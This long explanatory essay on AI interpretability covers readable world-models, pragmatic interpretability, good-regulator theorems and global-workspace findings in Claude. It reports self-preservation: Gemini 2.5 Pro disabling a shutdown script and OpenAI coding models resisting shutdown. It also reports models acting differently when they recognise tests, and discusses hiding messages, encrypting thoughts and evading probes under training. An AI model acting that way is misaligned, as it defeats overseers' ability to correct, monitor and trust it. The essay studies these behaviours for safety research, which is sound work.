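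*Dataset-assembly* is a problem because neither of the other two problems can be solved before the other. The process can't learn a concept until it can gather many examples of it, and it can't recognise examples of a concept it hasn't learned. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to solve this, and he described *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* as "little more than a stub".

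A commenter who works on algorithmic information theory thought the plan required something close to a complete solution to program induction, which means inferring programs from data. Ruthenis replied that any ambitious project sounds impossible when described in the terms of the wrong field, just as travelling at 120 kilometres an hour would have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding before the car existed. He meant to use ideas from outside program induction, including information theory and the mathematics of natural abstractions. The commenter answered that program-induction researchers had combined their methods with neural networks for years, had proposed layered representations for decades, and would need to hear what Ruthenis had that they lacked. Ruthenis promised to reply privately because he didn't want to describe his advantage in public.

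As of late March 2026, Ruthenis had posted nothing further about the agenda on the forum where he published it. At the end of 2023, he had hoped to have solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. His silence is only weak evidence of failure, because he thinks a powerful compression algorithm could help people build dangerous AI and that nobody should publish one openly. One grant-maker who put $40,000 into the work thought it would probably come to nothing, but that it was cheap and neglected enough to be worth funding.

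### What the model should be about

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, objected that building a good world-model takes an agent that wants something. There is no end to the things one could learn, and only a purpose makes some of them worth knowing. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could learn more about them than anyone ever has, for instance by testing whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. The problem is worse for inventions, because there are so many more possible ones.

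Ruthenis answered that people can supply the purpose by choosing data about the subject they want to understand. The model wouldn't have to hold every possible invention, because an operator who understood it could choose which of its concepts to combine, as a person can imagine a triangular light bulb. This works for anything that follows from data someone has already collected, but compressing data doesn't replace running an experiment, so if nobody has recorded what the sheep ate, the model won't contain the answer.

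Another commenter worried about the agents inside the model. An accurate model has to represent people and other agents, because they shape much of what happens in the world. If a represented agent worked out that it was in a simulation, it might try to influence the people outside. Ruthenis lists this among the main ways his plan could fail. He would leave agents out of the data where possible, since a model of biology might be enough for medical research. Where agents have to be included, the model could summarise their behaviour without simulating them step by step, as a mathematician can write sin(x) without adding up its infinite series.

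The commenter doubted that anyone could keep agents out, because people choose what to observe and record, and their choices leave traces in the data. Ruthenis thought that a hostile agent arising in the model might manipulate whoever read the model, so reading it would no longer be a reliable safety check. A model that contained nothing about people would also lack the concepts of human values and intentions that Ruthenis had wanted to find in 2023.

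### Training an AI inside a model that people wrote

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed a related programme for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The original plan was to combine scientific world-models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would limit the risks of other AI agents. Experts would use advanced AI to help write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid. An AI would then learn to run the grid inside that model and would have to come with a proof that it stayed within agreed safety limits. This AI could be an unreadable neural network, because people would only have to understand the model and the limits.

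Having experts choose the concepts avoids most of Ruthenis's unsolved problems, but it limits the model to what they think to include. A proof about the delivery robot might cover every corridor and pedestrian but not the frozen loading bay camera. The approach also takes a lot of work. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to model how its supply chains operate.

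ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still has a budget of £59 million, but ARIA cancelled its original plan to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning. Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the money went to mathematical tools for modelling and proof because AI was advancing faster than expected. She also judged that countries were less likely to agree in time to let powerful AI act only through a gatekeeper. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is putting £22 million into eight projects that use AI to prove that software and hardware are secure.

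Neither reason for the change suggests that readable models don't work. But the cancelled part would have been the best test of training capable AI inside them. The programme still includes a common language in which AI agents and human experts can write formal models together, and tools that help people check them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to understand those. The programme also plans to compare a running system's observations with its model and flag any mismatch, which might catch the camera after all.

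### A world-model kept in text and code

Having a language model write the world-model would be a more direct way to get a readable one. The language model would act as the planner, looking things up in a large body of notes, reasoning about them, and revising them as it learned. Ruthenis had considered this, and he doubted it for several reasons. The wording and concepts would drift away from ones that people understand. If researchers forced the text to stay readable, the language model could still hide messages in it, and a large web of linked notes would give it many places to do so. Even if they prevented that, he expected terabytes of densely connected text, with each query producing a great deal more. Every step of a query would also require a full run of the language model, whereas a trained network performs only the operations it needs. Forcing the notes to be more readable would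 make the system more wasteful.

Some of these objections apply less to code than to prose. A program that simulates falling parcels runs without consulting a language model at each step. People have written large simulators, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for simulating light, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Each may be too complex for one person to understand fully, but a reader can look up any part. Researchers have also built agents that write code to predict what happens in simple grid games.

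A world-model written in code doesn't remove or expose the knowledge that the language model already has. A language model that keeps notes still has a world-model in its parameters, and nothing forces it to plan from the notes alone. For example, the robot's notes could list every room and camera correctly, but the language model steering it might also have learned in training that cameras often freeze after a power cut. It could use that fact to plan its route without writing it down.

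## The case for aiming at partial understanding

If a language model can steer the robot using a fact about cameras that it never writes down, someone still has to look inside the model. Many researchers now think they should look for specific things, such as whether the model predicts that a camera will be wrong, instead of trying to read everything. Some believe reading everything is impossible, while others think only that it would take too long or that their time is better spent elsewhere.

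### Three meanings of full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding. The top comment under it is a short and rather effective attack on that goal. The commenter asked what Gao meant by full understanding and went through three possible answers.

No one can answer every question about an AI unaided, because an AI absorbs more detail from the world than a person can hold in their head.

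Researchers also can't answer any single question perfectly, even with plenty of time, because something elsewhere in the AI might overturn the answer. Suppose someone asks whether the robot will ever leave a parcel unattended in the loading bay. Tracing the features that represent the loading bay isn't enough, because a feature that seems to be about floor tiles might affect the answer in combination with another one. A world-model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs to rule out, plus larger combinations. An argument that rules them all out together, rather than one at a time, has to cover the whole network.

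The last possibility is to settle for strong but fallible arguments. The commenter used to be more hopeful about these, and lost confidence partly because of how networks respond to experiments. Researchers often test what a part does by switching it off, but in some networks other parts then make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. If the robot can determine that a side door is locked from either a sensor or the time of day, switching off the part that reads the sensor may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the part is useless. Some networks also contain "negative heads", components that push against the answer the rest of the network promotes. The commenter also couldn't see why work that settled for such arguments should still count as ambitious.

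That last complaint is partly about terminology. A fallible account of most of a network would still be far more than anyone has now. The argument about single questions is the one that threatens Ruthenis's position, but he can answer that if everything in the world-model shares a format, a program can search all of it without anyone having to hold it in their head. The objection still applies to anything outside the format and to effects that appear only when entries combine.

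The commenter wanted the work to continue. They liked most of the projects and thought many were more likely than the alternatives to apply to future systems, but they disliked the habit of saying how good it would be to have something that is probably impossible.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

In December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Their experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason. They had spent much of 2024 on the technique, hoping it would give them a readable version of any activation. They measured progress by how accurately a small number of active features could reconstruct the original activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but it was much less clear what people could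 do with one that had improved but was still imperfect.

Members of the team, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, therefore tried a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They wanted to detect, from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 model, whether a user was asking for something harmful. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into complying. Others contained alarming text but were harmless, because the user only wanted a word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

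The researchers compared a linear probe, which multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, with a detector that used only a few of the features found by a sparse autoencoder. They expected the second detector to cope better with new jailbreaks, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But the linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A single feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

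Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did significantly worse on the new prompts than the probe trained on the original activations. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to read a world-model through a list of features, because it means the original activations contained useful information that the features had lost. The researchers could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a concept that Gemma has, or whether Gemma has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe was combining many.

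The features did help the researchers notice flaws in their data, such as a difference in how often prompts ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could do this about as well. The two papers share authors, including Nanda, so they are not fully independent, and both cover only one technique.

Nanda and his colleagues also listed broader obstacles. Larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones left in their errors, so those errors aren't just noise. Modern models write long chains of reasoning, read them back and use tools over many rounds, so the calculation to be explained is much longer than one pass through a network. Some researchers train networks to be readable from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become efficient enough for the largest models.

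The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Nearly all the successes have come from the legible part. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to look for ways to limit the harm it can do. Someone who wants a complete reading has to understand the tail too, which probably includes the robot's knowledge that the loading bay camera freezes after a power cut.

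### How the team works now

The team can't directly measure progress on its real goals, because they concern AI systems that do not exist yet. It picks a goal that would help, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they think someone is testing them. Then it looks for a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make the researchers believe they had got closer to the goal.

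Their favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, an improvement on earlier models, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt suggesting a test and on one suggesting real use, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda pointed out that aiming for near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result, which needed only a single pair of prompts. The method could mislead, because the subtraction might itself have encouraged bad behaviour. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should always check for it.

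The team tries the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers started by reading its written reasoning. The model had been told both to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and it seemed confused about which took priority. Once the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such a prompt, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

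Researchers on the team can still follow their curiosity, usually for about two weeks, before they look for an objective test of what they have found. They can extend this period, preferably only once. The obvious danger is choosing a proxy task that is easier than the real problem. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score well on a poor benchmark but miss any model that lies more carefully.

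### Finding out what a model knows

This approach is quite useful to someone who already has a question in mind. The robot's owners could freeze the camera pictures during 200 runs, leave them alone during another 200, and train a linear probe to tell the two sets of runs apart. If the probe worked, they would have a simple way to detect frozen pictures in the loading bay without understanding anything else about the network.

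Researchers can also try to extract information that a model doesn't reveal when asked. One method is to force the model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. The team that tested this reports that it was the best available method for extracting secrets. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Some succeeded, but they had access to training data that included the documents used to plant the goal, so they could have found it partly by searching the data.

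Sparse autoencoders are more useful when people don't know in advance what to look for. Researchers studying why models make things up came across features they hadn't been looking for, which seem to indicate whether a model has information about the person or thing under discussion. Changing these features made a model invent facts about things it had no information about, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions.

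David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, argues in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that the field's most important job is to expand what people understand, for example by teaching them things that AIs have learned and no human knew. He thinks there is too little of this research, which is closer to Ruthenis's later plan, where people consult a world-model for knowledge they lack. This research doesn't require a complete reading of the model, since a person can learn one new idea from it without understanding the rest.

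Partial methods don't provide a list of everything the model knows. Someone has to suspect the cameras before building a probe for frozen ones, and the features that people find by chance are the ones that happen to be noticeable. Labelled examples are also hard to make for cases that people can't judge. A probe trained on freezes that the owners staged may not work on a tampered picture that fools the owners, which is the difficulty with the diamond in the vault.

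### Gao's reasons for aiming higher

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed message reveals very little, and together they can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's state at every step, often reveals at once that the programmer had made several wrong assumptions. Gao thinks that understanding a network's mechanisms would help in the same way when outside behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming.

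The Gemini case is awkward for this argument because the researchers got a convincing answer from what the model had written. But that depends on models writing down their reasoning, which they may do less in future. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. This strengthens the case for looking inside networks, though Lindsey concludes that Anthropic needs better monitors of activations, a much more modest goal than Gao's debugger.

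Gao's other reason is that people who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of knowing when a new kind of AI will break it. People sometimes repair software by changing settings that sound relevant until it works again, and such repairs tend to fail without warning. A commenter on Nanda's post made a similar point about forcing the start of a model's answer. This works because current models don't guard against it, so it will probably stop working as they get smarter.

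Nanda's team replies that it is hard to predict which knowledge will carry over, and that much of the field's detailed work on older models hasn't. They also expect the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, at least if those systems arrive soon. Both sides are guessing about systems nobody has seen. Gao's point seems right about understanding in general, but a full account of one network might not transfer, because much of it would be details specific to that network.

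### Training against a partial signal

Another commenter on Gao's essay argued that many partial methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which limits how useful they can become. Suppose the owners penalise the robot whenever it leaves parcels in the loading bay while the frozen-camera probe is active. Training could reduce the penalty by making the robot leave parcels elsewhere, but it might well be easier to change how the network stores the fact that the camera is frozen, so that the probe no longer detects it. Using the probe only to choose between finished versions of the robot would greatly reduce this pressure but not remove it.

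The commenter thought deeper understanding would let people correct the cause of the problem and might also be harder to evade. Someone replied that in the worst case an AI could encrypt its thoughts, leaving nothing to monitor.

This is a serious problem for partial reading, and complete reading doesn't automatically avoid it. Ruthenis suggested rewarding the robot according to where its world-model places the parcel, which also optimises against a reading. A complete reading would have the advantage that people could read the network again after training and find the fact wherever it had moved, but only if their method still worked on the changed network.

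### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 blog post by yogesh, argues that Nanda's approach tries to judge research both by whether researchers learned something true about the model and by whether some metric improved. Research that uses a network's internals takes extra effort but has to compete with methods that ignore them, so the projects that survive are the ones that score best on the metric. The blogger advises researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

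The main example was natural language autoencoders, for which Anthropic trained Claude to turn its own activations into ordinary text. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe things the activation doesn't contain. These explanations might improve a safety measure, but they are a poor guide to what the model knows because they may not be faithful.

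Nanda had already partly answered the blogger's worry. A proxy task can test a prediction that follows from an explanation and might turn out false. For instance, if a single pattern of activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply, and it does. This one test counts toward both scores. The worry still applies to explanations that take years to produce a testable prediction, because a two-week limit would eliminate most of them.

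Bau's defence of curiosity is also about work with no early practical benefit. In his story, Venetian glassmakers around 1600 made excellent spectacles, and Galileo then used their glass to look at the sky, which nobody had a practical reason to do. After a reader objected that Galileo had been thinking hard about the great astronomical questions of his day, Bau agreed and revised the story. The revised version is closer to Nanda's advice to start somewhere promising, though Galileo didn't have to say beforehand what the benefit would be.

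### Impossible, too slow, or a poor use of the next researcher

Disagreement about complete reading is often hard to follow because people defend one claim with evidence for another.

The claim that complete reading is impossible is the hardest to establish. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a general version of it, in which faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless. Because this claim covers every possible method, the failure of sparse autoencoders can't prove it. The commenter on Gao's essay came close to making it, at least for perfect understanding, but Nanda's team said it could not rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment.

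The claim that complete reading is possible but too slow depends on how fast AI advances. Introducing an interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin described the barriers as too great to get there in time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, but he also thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Reliable diagnosis is also a much lower standard than complete reading. Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might have a billion, which would mean Anthropic had found 3% or less of the medium-sized model's features.

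AI tools could speed this up. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that one researcher, who could interpret 1.7% of a small model's neurons in 2023, put the figure at about 70% of a sample in October 2026. However, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda thought the researcher's standard was too loose. Ruthenis also believes that time is short, but sees that as a reason to gamble on a readable world-model.

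Nanda claims that complete reading is a poor use of the next researcher's time, which could be true even if complete reading is possible and worth pursuing. Suppose success would be worth 1,000 units of safety, and the 100 people already working on it have a 10% chance of achieving it. The expected value of their work is 100 units. If one more person raises the chance by 0.05 percentage points, that person adds half a unit, and would do better on a partial method that adds one. But if only ten people were working on complete reading, an extra person might raise the chance by half a percentage point and add five units.

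The answer therefore depends on how many people already do each kind of work, since each team that moves to practical problems weakens the case for others to follow. Nanda's team found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded, but they thought most interpretability researchers were drawn to basic science anyway and that more of them should move towards practical problems. At least one other large group has since done so. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

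## Whether a trained network has one world-model to read

Nobody can read an AI's world-model unless it has one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent machines don't need a world-model, because they can keep looking at the world itself. Researchers have since proved that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their world works. But the proofs don't establish whether that knowledge is stored in one place, like a map, or in thousands of separate rules.

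### What the theorems prove

The oldest attempt comes from the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired state, as a thermostat does. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the theorem doesn't extend far beyond its restricted setting. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper possibly the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics, then proved a more complex result now called the Gooder Regulator theorem.

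*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* applies the theorem to AI. An AI stores a summary of its training data in its parameters, and later chooses an action using that summary and whatever it can observe at the time. If it chooses optimally and the summary is as small as possible, the summary must contain everything in the data that bears on the choice. More exactly, it must match, one to one, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the possible states of the world after seeing the data. An AI that drives a car could discard what it learned about planes, but it would have to keep the link between heavy clouds and poor visibility.

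That seems a reasonable definition of a world-model, but a one-to-one match can hold however the information is arranged. If someone tore a street map into 60 pieces and put each piece in a different drawer, the pieces would still match the intact map one to one. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that its own theorem, Conant and Ashby's, and a simpler version by Wentworth all establish nothing about structure. The Gooder Regulator theorem also assumes optimal choices, which no trained network makes.

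The theorem that Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* allows for imperfect agents. Their agent receives a goal, observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as collecting a parcel, taking the lift and stopping at room 312, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and that

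|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof derives these estimates from the agent's choices. To learn how often the lift comes when the delivery robot calls it, a researcher could have the robot choose between two results, that the lift comes at most 15 times in 20 calls or that it comes more than 15 times. The robot meets its goal if the result it chose happens, so a robot that is good at reaching goals will usually choose the likelier one. If the researcher repeats this with other numbers in place of 15, the number at which the robot's choice changes shows roughly how often it expects the lift to come.

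The formula also shows how inaccurate an agent's world-model can be even when the agent performs well. Suppose a side door sticks one time in ten, and the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 21 sub-goals. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Guaranteeing an estimate within 0.01 would require the same performance on goals of up to 2,001 sub-goals. Even then, for an event with a one in 2,000 chance, such as a frozen camera picture, the estimate could be off by about 0.00075, which is more than the chance itself. The robot could therefore do its job very well with a world-model that leaves out camera freezes entirely.

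Richens and colleagues also showed that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, nobody can recover a useful estimate of how its environment behaves from its choices, even if the agent is optimal. An agent can therefore have a collection of habits like "slow down at corners" without having a world-model. It needs one when its goals take several steps.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its surroundings and that every state can be reached from every other. Neither assumption holds in the robot's building, because the robot sees only a picture of the loading bay and a broken parcel stays broken. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden surroundings and to randomness, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute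 a model.

The extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices, not its parameters or activations, so it doesn't locate the world-model inside the agent. A robot that consults one map and a robot that has a separate rule for every trip would yield the same estimates if they made the same choices.

The procedure doesn't require finding the world-model inside the network, but its output is a table of probabilities for every state and action, which can be too large to read. A building with 200,000 floor squares and 40 doors that can be locked or unlocked has about 2 × 10^17 states, even without counting the parcels. The table also describes what the agent's behaviour implies, which may not be what the network computes.

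### Why Ruthenis expects one model

Ruthenis argues that the world-model and the planner need a common format for the messages between them. He has separate reasons for expecting the knowledge itself to be in one place.

An AI that plans further ahead has to take more distant things into account. A robot delivering a parcel within a minute needs to know about one corridor, while a robot keeping a building running for a year needs to know about suppliers, holidays and the weather, and how they affect each other. An AI's ability to connect such facts limits how far ahead it can plan.

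Activities also affect each other. Ruthenis imagines an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If the two never overlap, it can have a separate model for each. But if its chess opponent is also arguing with it during the game, their strategy is evidence of how they think, and a heated argument may distract them from the board. The AI then has to use what it learns about one activity to update what it knows about the other.

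An AI could act in one area to get a result in the other, for example by starting an argument to win the game. Plans like that are another reason for the planner to have access to every fact.

A shared world-model would also make habits easier to learn. A habit as simple as "if you see bright light, close your eyes" can produce sophisticated behaviour if its trigger is an abstract fact, such as "this person is losing their temper". The difficult inference happens in the world-model, so each habit can stay simple.

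These are good arguments that an AI needs to combine its knowledge, but knowledge doesn't have to be stored together to be combined. A company's sales figures, staff records and building plans can be in three departments' files, in three formats, and a manager who wants to open a new office can ask each department for a one-page summary. The manager needs a way to ask and a common language for the answers. Somebody who intercepted all the summaries would learn a lot about the company without seeing the files.

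Ruthenis's last argument comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work mostly on their own, and a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. Ruthenis takes the strong evidence for such events as support for a single pool of knowledge that the brain consults for all general reasoning.

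The theory seems to me to support the company with three departments instead. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, and their colleagues (2026) write that in conscious processing the brain temporarily selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to every processor. They put the capacity of human working memory at three or four items and stress that most processing, such as recognising faces and keeping one's balance, goes on outside the workspace. So the brain pools only a little information at a time, and the knowledge it draws on stays with the processors.

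### Board games and video games

Othello has become a standard test because it has a definite state to look for. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. Researchers train a network only on lists of moves, then check whether its activations contain the board position, which the network was never shown. They have run a similar test with chess, and Dehaene and Naccache were impressed that a language model trained on games in written notation contained a detailed geometric encoding of the 8 × 8 board and an estimate of the opponent's strength.

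People disagree about what such results mean. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers who look for a coherent Othello board inside a language model find only pieces of one. The article calls these "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb that give roughly the right answer in particular situations and sometimes contradict each other. According to *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, studies of the networks' insides suggest robust world-models, while tests of their behaviour cast doubt on them.

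Both kinds of study could be right. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for each of the 64 squares, and every probe can detect from the activations whether its square is black, white or empty. The information is there, but the network might still work out each square with its own set of rules, and a rule for one corner might fail in positions that rarely come up in training. The probes would then score very well on ordinary games, even though the network would make strange moves in unusual ones. They would accurately show what the network usually concludes about the board, but not how it reaches those conclusions.

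*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that nobody should conclude from behaviour alone that a model lacks a robust world-model, unless they can show that the test brought out everything the model can do. This is reasonable, since people also fail tests on things they know. Claims that a model does have a world-model need the same caution, because finding a board state in a network with a probe is weak evidence if the network doesn't use it.

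In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), Zhang tested whether two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, use the information they store as well as whether they store it. Both had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS cuts each screen into pieces and predicts the next ones much as a language model predicts words, while DIAMOND produces the next screen by gradually removing noise from an image. Linear probes could read object positions and the score from both networks, and more complicated probes did only slightly better, so the networks store these facts in a simple form. When Zhang shifted the activations in the direction that a probe associated with, for example, a different ball position, the network's predictions changed to match. Some parts of IRIS also attended mainly to the pieces of the screen that contained game objects, and deleting those pieces damaged its predictions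 most.

IRIS and DIAMOND have very different designs but learned similarly simple representations, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to read a world-model. But people built both to be simulators, so the result doesn't show that a network will gather its knowledge together without being designed to. The two games also have only a handful of moving objects, so the networks probably didn't need separate models for different subjects.

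### Closed streets and a moved tower

The language model that gave directions in Manhattan had no such help, and it did much worse when researchers closed 1% of the streets. Even 1% affects a lot of journeys. If a route is 50 blocks long and each block has a 1% chance of being closed, the chance of meeting at least one closure is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. The model's failure fits Quanta's description of a corner-by-corner patchwork of conflicting guesses. It is also compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to agents that succeed at a wide enough range of goals. Giving directions on an unchanging street network, however well, evidently isn't a wide enough range.

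Ruthenis's own evidence against a unified world-model comes from editing facts in language models. Researchers can use a technique called ROME to edit a single association, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then answers questions about the tower as if it were in Rome. But when they ask about Rome, the model doesn't mention the tower, though it should if it stored everything about Rome in one place. Edits to a category also don't carry over to its members, so changing a fact about cheese doesn't change the corresponding facts about particular kinds of cheese.

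Nanda's part of the external commentary helps explain this. When a language model reads "Michael Jordan", it combines the two words into something like a database key and looks up facts about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago". The lookup happens before the model can determine whether any of those facts will be needed, and later parts of the network pick out the relevant ones. If facts are stored by key, then "Eiffel Tower" can lead to "Rome" while "Rome" leads to a separate entry that the edit didn't change.

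A paper telephone directory has the same limitation, because it is hard to find a name in it from a number, but it is still one directory in one format. So a network's failure to answer the reverse question doesn't prove that its knowledge is disorganised, but it does mean that the network stores the connection between the tower and the city at least twice, or only in one direction. Someone who finds one entry therefore can't assume that there are no others, or that correcting it will correct the network's knowledge of the connection.

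### Pooling on demand

Changing what a model is currently thinking about works better than changing what it has stored. In the Anthropic experiments, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed four of Claude's answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains this with global workspace theory, which Ruthenis had cited, and compares the patterns inside Claude to the brain's workspace.

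The best evidence that information is pooled comes from questions that need an unstated step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to think of a spider before it can answer 8. When researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. To test whether the shared patterns mattered more than other traces of the same idea, they took 90 such questions and split the activations that went with the unstated step into a part made up of shared patterns and the rest. The shared part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the shared patterns.

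A test with line lengths shows that information can also stay out of the pool. Claude can continue a passage in which every line has about the same number of characters, and it breaks its own lines in roughly the right place, which requires keeping count. But no numbers appeared among the shared patterns while it did this, and the line breaks didn't move when researchers changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46 without the change and 65 with it. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it answered F without the change and S with it. The count must therefore exist in one form that Claude uses to break lines and in another that it produces when a question requires it.

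The pool of shared patterns is also small. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the pool contained only about six of the words it had read at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. If the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared, including animals the list hadn't reached yet. The pool probably held the general idea of animals rather than 80 separate items.

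Much of what Claude can do doesn't depend on the pool. Researchers removed the ten strongest shared patterns at each point in the text, over a range of layers. In the most severe version, Claude could answer almost none of the questions that required an unstated step, and it became worse than a smaller model at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets. But it did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. Claude could apparently use much of its knowledge without putting it in the pool.

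Two of the invited commentaries question how unified even the pool is. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who wrote theirs for the AI welfare organisation Eleos, accept that some representations are privileged but aren't sure they form one stream. Some might be widely available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little contact between the two. The paper found parts of the network that specialise in copying the shared patterns from one word to later ones, but the Eleos group points out that these results are averages, so each part might copy only some of the patterns.

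Nanda is convinced that the pool exists. He and two junior researchers found much the same thing in Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from another developer, but their replication was only partly successful. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or because the model was weaker. In questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, which may mean that the questions were too easy for the model to need that step.

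He also gives a reason why a network would pool some things and not others. Like Ruthenis, he expects a common format where many parts of a network produce and use a concept. But when only one part produces a piece of information and only one other part uses it, those two parts don't need the common format. The robot's information about the frozen loading bay camera could easily be of this kind, if it only affects whether the robot waits for a second picture before leaving a parcel.

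### Why the evidence is mixed

Ruthenis noted in 2023 that the evidence didn't clearly support a single world-model, and he considered three explanations. Networks may have one that researchers' tools fail to show, they may not be capable enough yet to need one, or there may be no pressure to develop one. He was fairly sure the answer was a mixture of poor tools and insufficient capability.

Poor tools certainly explain some of it. When he wrote, nobody had found the shared patterns in Claude, and the present method still misses part of what is there. It can't show how concepts are connected, so it would give the same list for "the spider ate the ant" and "the ant ate the spider". But poor tools don't explain the failure with directions in Manhattan, because there the model's own behaviour failed. The model may have had a better map than it used, and by the argument of *Beyond Behavioural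 Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, someone should rule that out. Still, anybody trying to predict what the model will do needs to read the patchwork it used.

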